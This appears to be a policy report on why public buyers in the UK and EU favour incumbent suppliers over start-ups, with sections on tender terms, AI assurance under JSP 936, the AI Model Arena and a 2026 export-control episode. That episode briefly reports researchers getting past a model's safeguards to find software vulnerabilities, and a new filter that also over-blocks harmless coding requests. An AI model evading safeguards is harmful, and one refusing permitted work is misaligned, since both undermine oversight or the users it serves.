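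A buyer may also prefer the incumbent because the newcomer could be worse. In the first example, suppose half of all start-ups have a 60 percent chance of success and the other half have a 10 percent chance. A buyer who can't tell them apart faces an average chance of 35 percent, just below the 38 percent at which the public gains. Buying from the incumbent is then the right decision, even though half the start-ups would have been better. An engineer who could identify the good start-ups would change the decision, but encouraging the buyer to take risks would not help tell them apart.

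In German data, it is hard to tell whether firms win repeat contracts because of their quality or because buyers are cautious. *Does Public Procurement Select (Real) Outsider Innovation* (Krieger, Steines and colleagues, 2026) matched survey data on 16,494 German firms to the larger public contracts they won between 2006 and 2023. Firms that had already won a particular type of tender were much more likely to win that type again, even after adjusting for size, age, credit rating and other differences. Among tenders judged on more than price, firms with products new to the German market had an advantage only if they had never won that type of tender before.

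So German buyers do sometimes choose newcomers with new products. But repeat wins could mean that buyers feel comfortable with firms they know, that those firms did good work, or that the firms had learned how to write a winning bid. The data also don't show who bid and lost, so previous winners may win more partly because they bid more. Buyers also often have no choice of supplier. Krieger and colleagues cite European Court of Auditors figures showing that more than 40 percent of competitive procedures in the EU now attract a single bid. An official who receives only the incumbent's bid may accept it without being averse to risk.

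### How to tell the explanations apart

The failure rate of contracts with newcomers would be a useful measure. If officials only sign when a start-up looks 95 percent likely to succeed, nearly all of those contracts should succeed, which would suggest that officials are too cautious by the public's standard. A buyer using the 38 percent threshold would have quite a few failures, but larger successes would make up for them. If the main problem is that buyers can't judge the technology, newcomers should win few contracts, with very mixed results. If newcomers are worse than incumbents, even those that win contracts should deliver less value on average.

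Comparing small incumbents with large newcomers would help show whether buyers avoid small unknown firms because small contracts take more effort to handle or because the firms are unfamiliar. If the reason is effort, small familiar firms should struggle as much as small unknown ones, whereas if it is unfamiliarity, a large foreign company selling to the ministry for the first time should struggle too. A buyer could also hide bidders' names from the evaluators in some tenders. If unknown firms then scored higher with the same kind of bid, part of their disadvantage would come from their name and not their product, though evaluators in a small market might guess who wrote each bid.

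The best evidence on why buyers prefer familiar suppliers would come from changing one thing at a time. A ministry could randomly assign each buying team one of four changes: the loan of technical advisers, a shorter procedure for small contracts, permission to carry unspent money into the next year, or an assurance that auditors will check the reasons for a purchase rather than each step of the form. It could then see which change brought in more newcomers and whether their products worked, provided it recorded how each contract turned out. Uyarra argues that the UK government can't yet see well enough what it buys, from whom, on what criteria and with what result.

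## Which tender terms keep young firms out?

Tender terms can exclude a start-up before any official has compared its product with a rival's. Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, argued in *Neufassung der Unterschwellenvergabeordnung* (2026) that too few young German firms take part in public tenders, and that those that try often fail to meet the requirements for bidders. Bitkom has an interest in looser terms, but a panel of experts similarly concluded in the European Commission's *Overcoming Legal Barriers for the Uptake of Innovation Procurement in the EU* (2025) that European public buyers often exclude start-ups unjustly.

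The panel's members came from all 27 EU countries and six others, including the UK, the US and China. They compared laws and practice country by country, which can show that a barrier exists but not how many firms it stops. The panel also found that EU law already permits the friendlier terms it recommends, and that a small group of experienced buyers uses them. Most buyers don't, and the panel thinks this is because the directives neither explain how nor encourage them to.

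The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) limits the terms that public buyers can set in civil tenders. In the UK, the Procurement Act 2023 does this for both civil and defence tenders. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act to replace the 2014 directive. Adoption is unlikely before late 2027, according to *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* by the law firm Jones Day, and the rules would apply two years after adoption, according to *From three Directives to one Regulation* by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Start-ups will therefore probably bid under the present EU rules until at least late 2029.

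| | 2014 EU directive | UK Procurement Act 2023 | Proposed EU Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum yearly turnover | Up to twice the contract value, or more if justified | No figure, but must be proportionate | Up to half the contract value |
| Past work | Buyer may ask for references | Buyer may ask, but not for a contract with one particular body | Public-sector experience only if the contract's complexity justifies it |
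| Specification | Outcome or technical description | Outcome wherever appropriate | Innovation procedure starts from a problem |
| Lots | Divide or give reasons | Divide or give reasons | Buyer must consider dividing |
| Minimum weight for quality | None | None | 30%, or 50% for labour-intensive work, with exceptions |
| Intellectual property | Buyer may state whether it requires a transfer | No general rule | Supplier generally keeps it in the innovation procedure |

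### Turnover

A minimum turnover requirement protects the buyer from a supplier that collapses mid-contract. It also prevents a small firm from depending on the buyer for nearly all its income, which would make the firm awkward to drop. But it can keep out firms that are growing quickly from a low base, including some with plenty of money in the bank.

A hypothetical software firm with a yearly turnover of €1.5 million bids for a €2 million contract to run appointment booking for a hospital in the EU. Today the hospital can require a yearly turnover of up to €4 million, which would exclude the firm. Under the proposal it could require at most €1 million, and the firm would meet the requirement. The present ceiling is looser than it sounds because it compares one year's turnover with the value of the whole contract. If this contract runs for four years, it brings in €500,000 a year, and the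 hospital can require a yearly turnover eight times that.

Today, the ceiling protects a firm with €1.5 million in turnover only on contracts worth up to €750,000. The proposal would extend that protection to contracts worth up to €3 million. The present ceiling also allows exceptions in justified cases, such as contracts with special risks, and a hospital buying an unfamiliar AI product could plausibly claim one.

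The UK had the same ceiling until the Procurement Act 2023 replaced the regulations that contained it. The Act sets no figure, but requires a buyer's conditions to be a proportionate way of checking that the supplier can do the work, given the nature, complexity and cost of the contract. That could be stricter than the EU rule in a simple case, but it is harder to enforce. A firm can easily check whether a buyer has exceeded a fixed ceiling, but to contest proportionality it has to argue with the buyer it hopes to sell to, or sue.

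It isn't clear how much a lower ceiling on required turnover would change. It would affect only buyers who would otherwise have asked for more than half the contract value, and it wouldn't help a new firm with no turnover. That firm needs another way to show it can stay in business, such as a bank statement or a letter from its investors. The 2014 directive lets a firm with a valid reason offer other documents, but only if the buyer considers them appropriate. The European Commission's panel wants start-ups always to have an alternative to turnover, and I expect this would matter more to very young firms than the exact ceiling.

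None of this would apply to most military purchases. A European Commission draft that leaked in July 2026 put defence and security buying outside the new Act. Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law, does not list the separate 2009 defence directive among the laws to be repealed. That directive has no numerical ceiling on turnover and requires only that minimum levels be proportionate, so a European defence ministry could still require the €4 million turnover from a drone start-up.

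### Past contracts

References are useful to buyers because they show whether a firm has done similar work before and are hard to fake. But requiring them excludes new firms, whatever the quality of their product. The 2014 directive lets buyers ask for a list of the main goods or services a firm has supplied over the past three years, to public or private customers. A firm bidding to supply a hospital can therefore list sales to private clinics, unless the hospital insists on public customers.

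The proposal would stop the hospital from insisting, unless the contract's complexity justified it. That exception could be large, because buyers can call almost any AI system complex and are most likely to want reassurance when buying one. Buyers could also still ask for private references, which a firm in its first year may not have.

A start-up can rely on another firm's experience, but the directive then requires that firm to do the part of the work that calls for it. Suppose the hospital wants a supplier that has already run booking for a large hospital. If the start-up relies on a firm that has, that firm must run the booking, and the start-up becomes the junior partner of a company that would otherwise have been its rival.

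A firm that meets the minimum requirements can still be excluded by a shortlist. The buyer can invite only the five strongest applicants, ranked by, for example, how many similar contracts they have completed. Lowering the limit on how much turnover buyers can require does not help a firm ranked sixth. The leaked draft appeared to remove this kind of shortlisting, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation*, so buyers would have to negotiate with every bidder that met the minimum. A buyer expecting many bids might respond by raising the minimum as far as the law allows.

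The draft also let buyers omit selection criteria. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026) treats this as a significant relaxation meant to help SMEs, but warns of tensions in complex purchases where a supplier's capacity matters. The warning is fair, because if nobody checks the firm, evaluators must judge from the offer alone whether it can deliver, which takes technical staff that many buyers lack.

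### Insurance and liability

Insurance pays the buyer when a product causes damage that the supplier couldn't afford to put right. The 2014 directive lets buyers ask for an appropriate level of professional cover. For a small firm, the difficulty is often having to pay for that cover while it is still bidding. The UK bans buyers from requiring the contract's insurance before award, so a firm can buy the policy once it has the income. The European Commission's panel proposed a similar approach to finances generally, giving start-ups time between the award and the start of the contract to reach the required level.

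Neither the directive nor the UK Act caps the liability that a buyer can write into a contract. Unlimited liability fully protects a buyer only if the supplier can pay, so it is worth very little against a start-up. Say a booking failure costs the hospital €10 million and the firm has assets of €500,000. The hospital can recover €500,000 at most, and the firm goes bankrupt. A clause capping liability at €5 million, with insurance for the same amount, would get the hospital ten times as much. Careful founders may also refuse to sign a contract with unlimited liability.

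### Security clearance and cyber certification

Defence buyers have good reasons to check who can see their data and how well a supplier protects its systems, but clearance rules make it hard for start-ups to qualify. Hussain (2026), who worked at the Ministry of Defence and now invests in defence start-ups, explains in *How To Start a Defence Tech Startup in the UK* that a start-up can't apply for its own security clearance. A government customer or a company that already holds clearance for its premises has to sponsor it. So a start-up needs a customer or an established supplier behind it before it can do work that requires clearance.

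The government doesn't publish how long the checks take, but founders and officials told Hussain they take six to twelve months. If the drone start-up hired four engineers at £6,000 a month each and they had no other work while waiting nine months for clearance, the delay would cost £216,000, or about 14 percent of its £1.5 million bid, a cost that an incumbent with cleared staff would avoid.

Cyber certification is more manageable. Most Ministry of Defence contracts require Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate, and many require the stricter Cyber Essentials Plus. The ministry also assigns each contract a cyber risk level, with controls the supplier must meet. Hussain says meeting these requirements is cheap if done early and painful if done in a hurry, and warns that a firm can win the competition and still lose the contract over security.

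Changing when firms must get clearance would be a safer way to help than lowering the standard. A small firm with a badly protected network puts secrets at risk just as a large one does. The EU's 2009 defence directive lets buyers give firms without clearance extra time to get it, if the contract notice mentions the option. A ministry could also sponsor clearance when it pays for a trial, so that the firm has it before a larger contract comes up.

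The proposed EU Act would add to these checks in civil buying. Buyers would have to consider risks such as cyber-attacks and espionage at every stage of a purchase, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. Firms would enter their essential data only once, which should save small bidders some work, but buyers who have to consider espionage may well ask for more certificates.

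### Specifications and lots

A detailed specification makes offers easy to compare and new equipment more likely to work with what the buyer already has. But if a hospital asks for booking software that runs on its own servers, with a licence for each member of staff, it rules out a firm that provides booking as an online service and charges per appointment.

EU law lets a public buyer describe either the result it wants or the technical features. UK law goes further by barring buyers from specifying a design, a particular licensing model or a list of features where they could appropriately specify performance instead. The UK rule seems weak in practice, because the buyer decides what is appropriate and a firm has to challenge that decision before the deadline, while still hoping to win the contract. The European Commission's panel found that European buyers underuse specifications that describe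 the problem. The proposed innovation procedure would start from a problem and move through market consultation, testing and validation to a purchase, but buyers would not have to use it.

Large contracts exclude firms that do one part of the job well. A hospital that buys booking, patient records and billing together runs one competition instead of three, and can hold a single supplier responsible when the parts don't work together. EU and UK law both require buyers to divide such contracts into lots or explain why they haven't. Buyers can easily write an explanation, and the proposal's duty to consider lots doesn't look much stronger.

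Dividing a contract into lots can also lower the turnover a buyer may require, because the EU ceiling generally applies to each lot separately. Splitting the €2 million booking contract into four equal lots would cut the maximum requirement from €4 million to €1 million per lot. The hospital could then admit the €1.5 million firm without waiting for the new Act, but it would have four contracts to manage and possibly four suppliers to coordinate.

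### Payment

Paying only for finished work protects taxpayers from paying for nothing, but it also makes the supplier finance the work. Suppose installing the drone detector takes six months and costs the start-up £60,000 a month. If the ministry pays on acceptance and takes 30 days to settle the invoice, the firm spends £360,000 and receives nothing until the end of the seventh month. With monthly invoices that cover its costs, the firm would never be more than £120,000 out of pocket, and the ministry would pay the same total.

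UK law gives public bodies 30 days to pay, and contractors on public contracts the same time to pay their subcontractors. EU law generally sets a 30-day limit for public bodies too, with up to 60 days in some cases, including health care. The proposed Act would add prompt-payment duties down the supply chain. These limits run from roughly the time of the invoice or delivery, so they don't help a firm whose contract allows no invoice for six months.

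The European Commission's panel recommended faster payment for start-ups and more advance payment, which current rules allow but buyers rarely use. It also complained that firms get little time to prepare offers while buyers take a long time to award contracts, and a start-up has to pay its staff during that wait. The buyer may lose an advance if the firm fails. A bank guarantee would protect the buyer, but a bank is likely to want a cash deposit from a young firm before giving one, which ties up the money the advance was meant to free.

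### Who owns the result

Buyers ask for ownership of intellectual property partly to avoid vendor lock-in. A hospital that owns the code for its software, for example, can hire another firm to maintain it. But the code may be all a start-up has to sell to other customers or show to investors.

The clause can also raise the price. Suppose the booking software costs €1 million to develop and €600,000 to run over the contract. A firm that keeps its rights and expects five similar customers can charge this hospital a fifth of the development cost, for a total of €800,000. If it has to hand the rights over, it must recover the full development cost from this contract and charge €1.6 million. An established supplier with a finished product usually loses less, because such clauses tend to cover only what a firm develops under the contract.

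There is some evidence that these clauses put firms off. Christina Wainikka and Ellen Hausel Heldahl examined tender clauses and surveyed companies for the Commission. Wainikka reports in *Finally, a proposal on IP in public procurement* that many clauses failed to meet even the basic requirements of an intellectual property agreement, and that a substantial proportion of companies don't bid when a buyer demands extensive rights. Both researchers work for Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, which published the article, and companies may overstate in a survey how often a clause stops them from bidding.

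The panel advised buying only the rights the buyer needs, which usually means a licence to use the product. The buyer can guard against lock-in by adding a right to modify the software, or by having a third party hold a copy of the code and release it if the firm fails. With AI, the dispute over rights also covers the data and the trained model.

Under the proposal, suppliers would generally keep the rights to what they develop in the innovation procedure, unless an overriding public interest requires otherwise. A start-up that bids through an ordinary competition wouldn't get that default. The panel found that the special procedures for innovation that the EU has been adding since the 1990s have done little to increase innovation, because cautious buyers don't use them. The buyers most inclined to demand ownership may therefore be the least likely to choose the procedure that protects the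 supplier.

### How much quality counts

A start-up that meets all these terms still has to win on price and quality. The environmental campaign group ECOS says in *Public procurement to focus on long-term value, instead of short-term price tag* (2026) that present EU rules have let buyers award more than 60 percent of public contracts to the cheapest offer. The proposal would normally require quality to count for at least 30 percent of the score. Buyers could still decide on price alone if they explained how the specification or the contract conditions would secure quality.

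Suppose an incumbent bids €1 million and scores 60 out of 100 for quality, and a newcomer bids €1.25 million and scores 90. The buyer scores price out of 100 by dividing the lowest bid by each bid, so the incumbent gets 100 and the newcomer 80.

| Weight of quality | Incumbent | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 80 |
| 30% | 88 | 83 |
| 40% | 84 | 84 |
| 50% | 80 | 85 |

The incumbent is 20 points ahead on price and the newcomer is 30 points ahead on quality, so the newcomer wins only if quality counts for more than 20/(20 + 30), or 40 percent, of the total score. At the proposed minimum of 30 percent, the incumbent would still win. Even a perfect 100 for quality would give the newcomer only 86 points against 88.

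The minimum would help newcomers whose prices are closer to the incumbent's. At 30 percent, a firm with this quality score could charge nearly 15 percent more than the incumbent and still win, but it could not charge any more if the contract were awarded on price alone. At the 50 percent required for labour-intensive contracts, it could charge almost 43 percent more.

These results depend on the evaluators recognising the better product. If they doubt the newcomer's claims and give it 75 for quality instead of 90, it wins only if quality counts for more than 57 percent of the total score. The price formula matters as well. If the buyer took off one point for each percent above the lowest bid, the newcomer would get 75 for price, and the quality weight at which the two bids tie would rise from 40 to about 45 percent.

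A heavier weight for quality can also work against a start-up. The drone firm in the earlier example bid £1.5 million against its rival's £2 million, and scored 70 percent for quality against the rival's 80. It won when quality counted for 60 percent of the total score, but it would have lost if quality had counted for more than about 71 percent.

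## What makes AI harder to buy than other technology?

Turnover limits and clearance rules can exclude any young firm, whatever it sells, but AI also creates specific problems for the buyer. An AI product may behave differently a year after evaluators score it in a tender, even if nobody has changed it. The buyer has to judge it largely from trials, because its design reveals little. Part of its value lies in data and a trained model, which standard contract clauses don't cover. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a paper on US defence, links the slow adoption of many AI products to uncertainty about testing, assurance, acquisition and requirements.

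### A product that doesn't stay the same

Machine-learning models learn patterns from examples, so their performance drifts when conditions stop resembling those examples. The drone detector described earlier learned from recordings of particular drones. If attackers switch to quieter ones, or a new phone mast crowds the radio band, it will miss more drones even though its code hasn't changed.

If a drone detector catches 95 of every 100 drones at delivery and four fewer each month, it will catch 71 after six months and 67 after seven. An established product that still catches 70 would then be better, but an acceptance test on delivery day would not have revealed this.

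The supplier can retrain the model on recent recordings, but the ministry then has to test the new version. If retraining restores the detector to 95 and testing takes three months, the new version falls to 83 before it starts work. If its successor takes just as long, the version in use will catch only 71 by the time it is replaced. A two-week test would let each version start at 93. CSIS reports that the European Defence Agency, an EU body for military cooperation, noted in 2025 that defence AI needs updates too often for each one to go through a full qualification cycle.

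Testing is slow because engineers can't check a model piece by piece. In ordinary software, they can trace each requirement to the code that meets it, but in machine learning they often can't do this at the lowest level, according to the Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warned that the resulting safety risks may be hard to quantify. It said it could not yet prescribe a way to deal with them that didn't rely on safeguards in the surrounding system.

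Evidence of how well an AI system works comes mostly from trials, which must be large to be convincing. To be 95 percent confident that a detector misses fewer than one drone in a hundred, testers need it to detect about 300 in a row. Even then, the result applies only to the weather, drones and background noise on the days of the trial.

### Who holds the data and the weights

The Ministry of Defence's standard contract conditions deal with patents, designs and technical documents. CSIS points out that they were not designed for training data, the datasets used to evaluate a model, or the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine what the model does.

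The gap matters most when the contract comes up for renewal. Over four years, the air base's cameras record thousands of drones, gulls and helicopters. If the contract doesn't give the ministry those recordings in a usable form, only the start-up can train on them. A rival with an equally good method might then detect 80 drones in 100 against the start-up's 95, and the ministry would be locked in to the start-up.

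Demanding ownership of everything would cause the problems described earlier, since a start-up's weights may be its main asset. A narrower clause could give the ministry its own recordings and a right to keep using the trained model, while the start-up keeps the general model it began with. But that wouldn't settle who can reuse the trained model, whose weights reflect both the general model and the recordings. The start-up may want to sell it to an airport, but under JSP 936 a model developed with classified data takes at least the same classification, so the start-up couldn't freely reuse a model trained on secret recordings. The ministry would do better to agree reuse terms before the first retraining.

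### What JSP 936 requires

The directive covers every British defence project that includes AI. Its cover note describes it as an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

Project teams must give each use of AI one of five ethical risk ratings, based on the likelihood and impact of the harm that remains once safeguards are working. The part of the ministry running the project handles minor and moderate risks. Major risks need department-wide oversight, and severe or critical ones go to the Second Permanent Secretary (a senior official) or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. A project can need this higher-level approval even if its cost is below the usual threshold for it. A £300,000 trial of an AI weapon might therefore need more senior approval than a much larger contract for office software.

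Teams must test the system across the conditions it is meant for, including the extremes, and show that it behaves safely outside them. After an update, they must test old abilities as well as new ones, because a retrained model can lose skills. Once the system is in use, they must monitor its performance "at an appropriate rate". CSIS complains that nobody has turned this into concrete contract terms, so a supplier can meet its contract while its product gets worse.

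The ministry must be as confident in AI from outside suppliers as in AI it builds itself. Suppliers have to show that they are competent to deliver it. For safety-related uses, that includes having the right people, processes and experience. Teams must also document where all the training and test data came from. A start-up that builds on another developer's model has to argue convincingly that doing so hasn't undermined confidence in its product, and may struggle if that developer won't disclose its data.

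The directive makes testing and monitoring compulsory ("must"), but only recommends ("should") securing rights to data and models and checking whether foreign export controls could stop the ministry from running or changing the system. CSIS describes both recommendations as requirements, but a team in a hurry can sign a contract without following them.

JSP 936 lets a team justify AI that replaces an older system or a human decision by arguing that the risk is no greater than before. By that standard, a detector that misses five drones in 100 is acceptable if the present one misses 30. The directive also accepts that some systems can make individual mistakes, provided the overall result is good enough. But it forbids AI where evidence is so hard to gather that the risk is too great.

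### Testing models side by side

The ministry's AI Model Arena addresses the difficulty of judging a model before buying it. According to the Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (November 2025), the platform can assess up to 100 models at once on defence tasks, scoring them for performance, reliability, robustness and security. It grew out of a Royal Navy exercise in which the ministry first ran independent tests of several suppliers' models side by side. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* (2026) reports that the Arena went live in March 2026.

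In *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* (2026), the Ministry of Defence invited suppliers to submit models that recognise military objects for a swarm of autonomous drones. It promised to judge suppliers on how their models performed rather than on written proposals alone. The first stage ran from 16 September to 11 October 2026. Firms that got through would spend about two weeks working with military users on more realistic data, and those selected after that would continue in early 2027. A listing on the tender-tracking service Stotles, also titled *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* (2026), puts the value at £2.5 million.

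A good Arena score gets a model onto a shortlist for fuller tests before anyone uses it. The score shows how the model performs on prepared data, not how a detector would perform when connected to real cameras and watched by tired guards. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the ministry's guidance for industry asks for evidence about the whole system as well as the model's performance figures.

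Advai (2025), the British company that developed the Arena with the ministry, claims that the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times more models than a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money. Advai has a commercial interest in this claim, and a pilot also shows whether users want the product. But even a much smaller saving would help an office that currently chooses between models using written descriptions.

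### The six CSIS recommendations

CSIS credits the ministry with faster buying, including a new three-month route for software and AI, but argues that speed alone doesn't address drift, data rights or the shortage of staff who can judge a model. Its six recommendations pull in different directions on speed:

| Recommendation | What the ministry would do | Likely effect on buying |
|---|---|---|
| Train the buyers | Teach all procurement staff the basics and some in depth; borrow outside experts meanwhile | Faster once staff are trained |
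| Agree a shared vocabulary | Publish categories for describing AI systems | Faster comparison of offers |
| Make the Arena permanent | Fund it, add secure facilities and link its results to later monitoring | Faster selection, more checks in use |
| Write AI contract clauses | Secure data rights, continuity, the ability to switch, and disclosure of underlying suppliers | More duties at signature, easier exit |
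| Require assurance for the contract's whole life | Demand evidence at each stage, fund upkeep and agree in advance when to retrain | More checks, but quicker approval of routine updates |
| Build an assurance market | Publish minimum standards, certify assessors and buy testing from them | An extra certificate, possibly less repeated testing |

The recommendations on contracts and whole-life assurance add most of the checks, and those on staff, vocabulary and the Arena do most to save time. The most useful compromise is on assurance, where CSIS wants a short approval route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same setting, and full requalification for a new model design, a new setting or a changed risk. But retraining on fresh data can make a model lose old abilities, so JSP 936 would still require tests of them. The short route would save time mainly if the ministry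 had those tests ready to run automatically, which is a good reason to make the Arena permanent.

CSIS would apply the continuity and disclosure clauses only to contracts above "a defined threshold", which it doesn't set. A £1 million threshold would place the same duties on the drone start-up's £1.5 million contract as on one worth £100 million. A £5 million threshold would exempt the start-up's contract, though its detector protects the same air base. A threshold based on the directive's risk ratings would make more sense than one based on price.

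CSIS names an owner for each action on its list, unlike the ministry's action plan for small firms that techUK criticised. The Defence AI Centre has a role in all six recommendations, so a staff shortage there could delay them all. CSIS does not estimate what its proposals would cost suppliers.

### What civil buyers lack

Civil departments have similar difficulties, often with older computers. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending, covered skills, data and procurement together. Envirotec's *Significant challenges obstruct plans to use AI to support the public sector* (2025) reports an estimate that 28 percent of central government systems counted as legacy technology in 2024. Of the 72 highest-risk legacy systems, 21 still had no money for repairs, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy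 kit*.

Old IT systems make AI a worse purchase, whoever supplies it. A department that buys a model to spot errors in benefit claims needs the claims in a form the model can read. If half of them sit in a system that can't export them, any supplier's product will look poor in the trial. *New UK report on Use of AI in Government contains exportable lessons*, by the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells, lists the committee's main recommendations, which include dealing with legacy systems before putting AI on top of them, tightening spending controls on high-risk AI, and making a lasting plan for digital skills.

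Around half of the roles advertised in civil service digital and data campaigns went unfilled in 2024, according to Futurescot's report on the same inquiry. The MPs also worried that a few large technology suppliers dominated the AI market, and that government risked relying too heavily on particular companies. The two problems reinforce each other, because a department without engineers has more reason to hand the whole job to a firm with many of them.

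The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, had reached a similar view of digital buying generally. Government Transformation's *NAO highlights critical gaps in Government digital procurement* (2025) quotes its finding that government had not aligned "responsibilities, skills, and resources" to lead such purchases effectively. The Public Accounts Committee also said government lacked reliable data on what it was buying and asked it to fix this by autumn 2025, according to Computer Weekly.

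*Upskill civil servants so they can effectively use artificial intelligence* (Wired-Gov, 2025) covers the committee's later report on the staff who use the tools. These are the 290,000 officials who deliver services, over half of the civil service. Their skills matter for purchasing too, since they are likely to be the first to notice a model getting worse.

The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) sets out what audit and risk committees in public bodies should consider when their organisation plans, deploys and expands AI. If committees turn the guide into a checklist that only new AI purchases have to pass, officials may stick with the systems they have. The Chilean audits discussed earlier had a similar effect, pushing officials away from open competitions because these had more steps to get wrong.

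### The EU's clauses and legal duties

The EU has gone further than the UK in writing model terms. Its model contractual clauses for public purchases of AI, updated in 2025, come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. They cover risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and each side's rights to datasets. Using them is voluntary. They leave out payment, liability and most intellectual property terms, so a small town still needs a lawyer to turn them into a contract.

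The EU AI Act of 2024 puts duties on both suppliers of high-risk AI and the public bodies that use it, for example to help decide who receives benefits. The supplier must document the system, manage its risks and have its compliance with the Act assessed before sale. The public body must follow the supplier's instructions, appoint trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. It must generally also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and register that use in an EU database. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The Act doesn't cover AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

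Under the Act, a substantial update to a high-risk system triggers a new assessment unless the supplier planned and documented the change in the first one. A start-up that knows it will retrain its system every month can therefore describe the method and its limits at the outset. This resembles CSIS's short route, except that the supplier has to anticipate its updates.

### The models that disappeared for 19 days

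On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two models that the American company Anthropic had released three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order barred access by foreign nationals, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply, and calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model (one of the most advanced available).

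The government imposed the controls in response to a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported, and access returned on 1 July. The new filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so customers got back a slightly different product.

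Few public services had probably come to depend on models that had been on sale for only three days, though Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the damage it said the cut-off had caused. More importantly for buyers, a contract would have helped little. CSIS recommends minimum notice periods before a supplier withdraws a service, but a supplier can't give three months' notice of an order that takes effect at once. It also recommends depositing weights and training data with a neutral third party. This could work for the drone start-up's own detector, but a frontier developer would probably refuse to deposit its most valuable asset abroad, and an export order could cover the deposited copy too.

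Being able to switch models is better protection, but it takes preparation. In early March 2026 the Pentagon began testing replacements for Anthropic's Claude, three days after the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over its limits on military use. The Pentagon was still testing rival models with 25 "power users" in late May, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). A council has far fewer resources than the Pentagon, so it can't expect to switch quickly unless it has already tested a second model.

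Buying from a familiar supplier doesn't remove this risk. A large British contractor may run its AI service on the same American model as a start-up without the buyer knowing. CSIS proposes requiring suppliers above its threshold to disclose the models and components they use and the countries where the computing takes place. An evaluator with that information might find that a start-up running its own small model on a server at the air base is the safer choice.

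Besides the June order, OpenAI, another American developer, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that such steps amount to licensing. The administration calls its arrangements voluntary, but Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it has not published them, so it is unclear whether developers may share models with foreign governments. A British ministry planning a four-year contract therefore can't know how soon it will get the next version of a model.

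*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, expects the episode to strengthen demands for home-grown AI. It mentions a British group, including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, that plans to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. If governments respond to dependence on American AI companies by paying their largest defence contractors to build a substitute, start-ups may gain little.

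A domestic supplier can still lock in its customers. *Public Procurement Act* (2026), by the free software campaign group FSFE, warns that choosing a European firm doesn't guarantee control and that the EU's September proposal does too little about lock-in. It calls for public bodies to have the right to study, modify and share all the software they buy. For AI, a right to modify the code would be much less useful without the model's weights and the data needed to retrain it.

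### Do the checks favour large firms?

Assurance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of small contracts. If the evidence for one product costs £150,000, that is 10 percent of the drone start-up's £1.5 million contract but 0.75 percent of a £20 million one. JSP 936 also requires experience in safety-related work, which may put suppliers without a track record at a disadvantage even where the tender does not require past contracts.

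Shared testing has the opposite effect, because it lets a firm without references show what its product does. In the earlier example, half of start-ups had a 60 percent chance of success and half had 10 percent, so the average was 35 percent, just short of the 38 percent at which the public gains. If 80 percent of the good firms and 20 percent of the poor ones pass a test, four in five of those that pass are good. Their average chance of success is 50 percent, so buying from them becomes worthwhile. An incumbent gains less from such a test because the buyer already knows its work.

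The Defence AI Centre says the Arena creates a level playing field and helps small firms grow. The format suits small firms, but the September contest gave them little time to enter. The ministry published the notice on 3 September, held a question session on 9 September and, according to Stotles, closed entries on 15 September. Suppliers had to register on both the Arena and a separate list of approved suppliers. Twelve days was enough for a company with a bid team, but a founder who was away for a week could easily have missed the deadline.

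The balance between the two effects depends largely on whether buyers accept a test result more than once. If the ministry accepted Arena results as part of the evidence JSP 936 requires, and other buyers accepted them too, a start-up with five customers could spread its £150,000 cost over all of them. That would come to £30,000 each, or 2 percent of a £1.5 million contract. CSIS found no defined route for Arena results to feed into the assurance that continues after purchase. A small firm can currently win the contest and still have to pay for much of the evidence again.

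## Why do successful trials often end without an order?

Suppose the start-up pays for that evidence, and in a trial at the air base its detector catches the drones and mostly ignores the gulls. The guards want to keep it. Hussain describes a common outcome in which a firm impresses the soldiers who test its prototype, then hears nothing for eighteen months. This can happen even if nobody in the ministry doubts the product, because the people who paid for the trial usually don't control the budget for buying it in quantity.

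### Two budgets and four people

Innovation units pay for trials from small budgets that they can spend quickly. UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), which took over the Ministry of Defence's innovation bodies from 2025, has at least £400 million a year, equal to about 1.2 percent of what the ministry spent with UK industry in 2025/26. Money for production comes from equipment programmes, whose managers plan their spending years ahead. If the programme for the air base includes a new radar but no detection software, buying the start-up's product means taking money from something another official has promised to deliver.

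Founders often mistake enthusiasm for a commitment to buy. Keen, a venture capital firm that invests in defence, warns in a guide that a soldier can confirm that a system works, but that this "does not move money" (reported in Sawers, 2026, *Selling to the UK MoD is full of friction for defence startups*).

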